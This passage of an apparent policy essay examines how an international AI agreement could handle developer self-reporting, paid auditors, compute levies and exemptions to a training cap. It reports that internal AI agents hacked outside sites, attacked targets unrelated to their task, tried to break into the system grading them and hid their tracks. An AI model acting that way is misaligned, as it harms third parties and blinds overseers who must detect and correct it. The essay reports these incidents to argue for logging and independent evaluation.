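None of the arms control and environmental agreements that Finke surveyed specifies what would end the whole treaty. Finke recommends that the parties set a fixed period and, at the start, create an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, but it gives companies a date to lobby towards. Developers should be able to give that organisation evidence but not write the conditions.

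### Testing and reporting on itself

A developer has the best access to its own models, and sometimes it acts on what it finds. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model, which could find thousands of weaknesses in software, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The Center for American Progress reports that in July both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, with no outside body to confirm that the new safeguards were good enough.

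The OpenAI incident, the hack of Hugging Face, shows how hard it can be for a developer to know what to report. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system grading it. Puel adds that the agents hid their tracks. Amodei is describing a rival's failure, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

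A company can report only the incidents it notices, so the true number may be higher than the reported one, and a competitor that looked less carefully would appear to have a better record. A strict reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem, because deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, and AI agents that hide their actions can delay discovery. An agreement would also have to require developers to keep logs of what their models do and review them promptly.

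Embedded evaluators could help with this. Amodei proposes giving people from an outside group such as METR lasting, employee-like access to a company, so that they can report incidents and examine how it trains a model as well as the finished product. Anthropic has started working with some embedded evaluators. Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral steps modest, though no other laboratory had made such a commitment without waiting for its rivals.

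Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't make them leave. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. A law that guaranteed the evaluators' access would remove most of this difference. Boeing's authorised employees were in a weaker position than Anthropic's evaluators, because the company they were checking paid their salaries.

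Self-reporting also has little value in diplomacy. According to the Center for American Progress, before the September talks the United States floated the idea that American and Chinese laboratories should "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. Chinese state television had asked why the United States did not first submit its own companies to third-party audits. Beijing may have been seeking a rhetorical advantage, but neither government has much reason to trust the other's companies to assess themselves.

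### Paying the auditors

Auditors can fail in much the same way as classification societies. The leaked draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That would stop a developer from paying more for a favorable result, but the evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer in the hope of repeat business. An evaluator who earns $5 million a year from one developer would keep this year's fee after reporting a danger, but may lose the fee in every later year.

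Hashim objects that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence or set standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

A better idea, from Anthropic's published framework, is to assign assessors to companies at random, so that a developer can't reward a lenient assessor or drop a strict one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to assess a company's safety and security practices. This is broader than testing a finished model, and the auditor would need to see a good deal of confidential material. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, so there should soon be some experience to learn from.

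A levy would remove the financial link altogether, as it does in the international fund for oil spills, where the companies that pay have no vote on claims. Suppose testing costs $300 million a year and the training runs covered by an agreement total 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the levy were proportional to compute, the developer of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would owe $10 million. Renting enough H100s for that run at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million, so the levy would add roughly 7%. Google's industry-funded body could collect money this way, provided the government, not the contributors, chose the auditors.

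### A request to exceed the limit

Any cap on training compute will produce requests for exemptions. Suppose the parties have set a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer wants to use 3 × 10²⁵ to train a model that predicts which new drugs will damage the liver. The run would take about six weeks on 20,000 H100s. The developer applies through its own government, as inhaler makers did under the ozone treaty, and a committee judges the request by that treaty's criteria for essential uses.

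1. The use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. Drug safety qualifies. A model that handles only molecules should pass more easily than a general one, which could go on to do many things the committee never approved.
2. No feasible substitute may exist. The developer has already trained versions with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and these missed 20% and 16% of harmful drugs. If each tenfold increase cuts the misses by a fifth, the larger run would miss about 14.4%. The committee would ask whether an ordinary laboratory test could catch the same extra 1.6 drugs in every hundred.
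3. The applicant must keep the use as small as is economically feasible. On the same trend, a run of 2 × 10²⁵ would miss about 15%. It would therefore achieve over 60% of the improvement while exceeding the limit by half as much.
4. Existing stocks must be insufficient. Here the stock is the set of large models that developers trained before the limit took effect. If one of them can do the job, the applicant should rent access to it.

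On these figures the committee should refuse, unless the developer can show that laboratory tests miss the same drugs. The result would probably be different under the looser standard for methyl bromide, which accepts a "significant market disruption" as a reason, because nearly any developer that had fallen behind a competitor could claim one.

The fourth criterion needs particular attention because the United States kept getting permission to produce methyl bromide while it held more than a year's supply. A committee could avoid the same problem if developers had to register their existing large models. The committee would also want advice from groups with opposing interests, such as drug companies that hoped to use the new model and rival developers that had kept to the limit.

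Exemptions are riskier for AI than they were for chemicals because a trained model lasts indefinitely and anyone who obtains the weights can copy it. The gas in an inhaler is gone once a patient has used it, and next year's supply needs a new decision, whereas permission for a single training run is in effect permanent. The committee would have to attach conditions to the model as well as to the run, such as keeping the weights at a monitored site, limiting who may use them and deleting them on an agreed date.

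### Whether developers should have seats

The best argument for giving developers seats is that they learn things nobody else can find out in time. Outsiders would know much less about this year's incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Developers can also act before governments do. Anthropic let in outside evaluators while Congress was deadlocked, much as airlines gave up their liability limits years before a treaty required it. And developers disagree with each other, so officials can check Meta's claims against Anthropic's.

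Governments could get much of this knowledge by requiring developers to disclose it, without giving anyone a seat. But developers would then answer only the questions that officials thought to ask. The engineers on the ozone panel were valuable partly because they suggested substitutes that no government had known to ask about, and rivals on the committee could contradict them.

The best argument against giving developers a seat is that they earn their money from the activity an agreement would restrict. A cap on frontier training would limit their main product, which makes them more like cigarette makers than chemical companies. Anthropic's draft bill strengthens the argument, because the company that has asked most insistently for regulation privately offered Congress weaker terms than it proposed in public. Stanton reports that Amodei himself warns against trusting large technology companies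 to regulate themselves.

The comparison with tobacco fits a cap much better than an agreement on testing. Under a testing agreement, a developer can still sell any model that passes, and a reputation for safe models may even help its sales. Developers' engineers could reasonably sit on the technical committees of such an agreement, alongside rivals and independent testers, if the committees published every submission. Under a cap, they should appear only as witnesses. Excluded developers could still lobby their own governments, so the parties would need to publish those contacts too.
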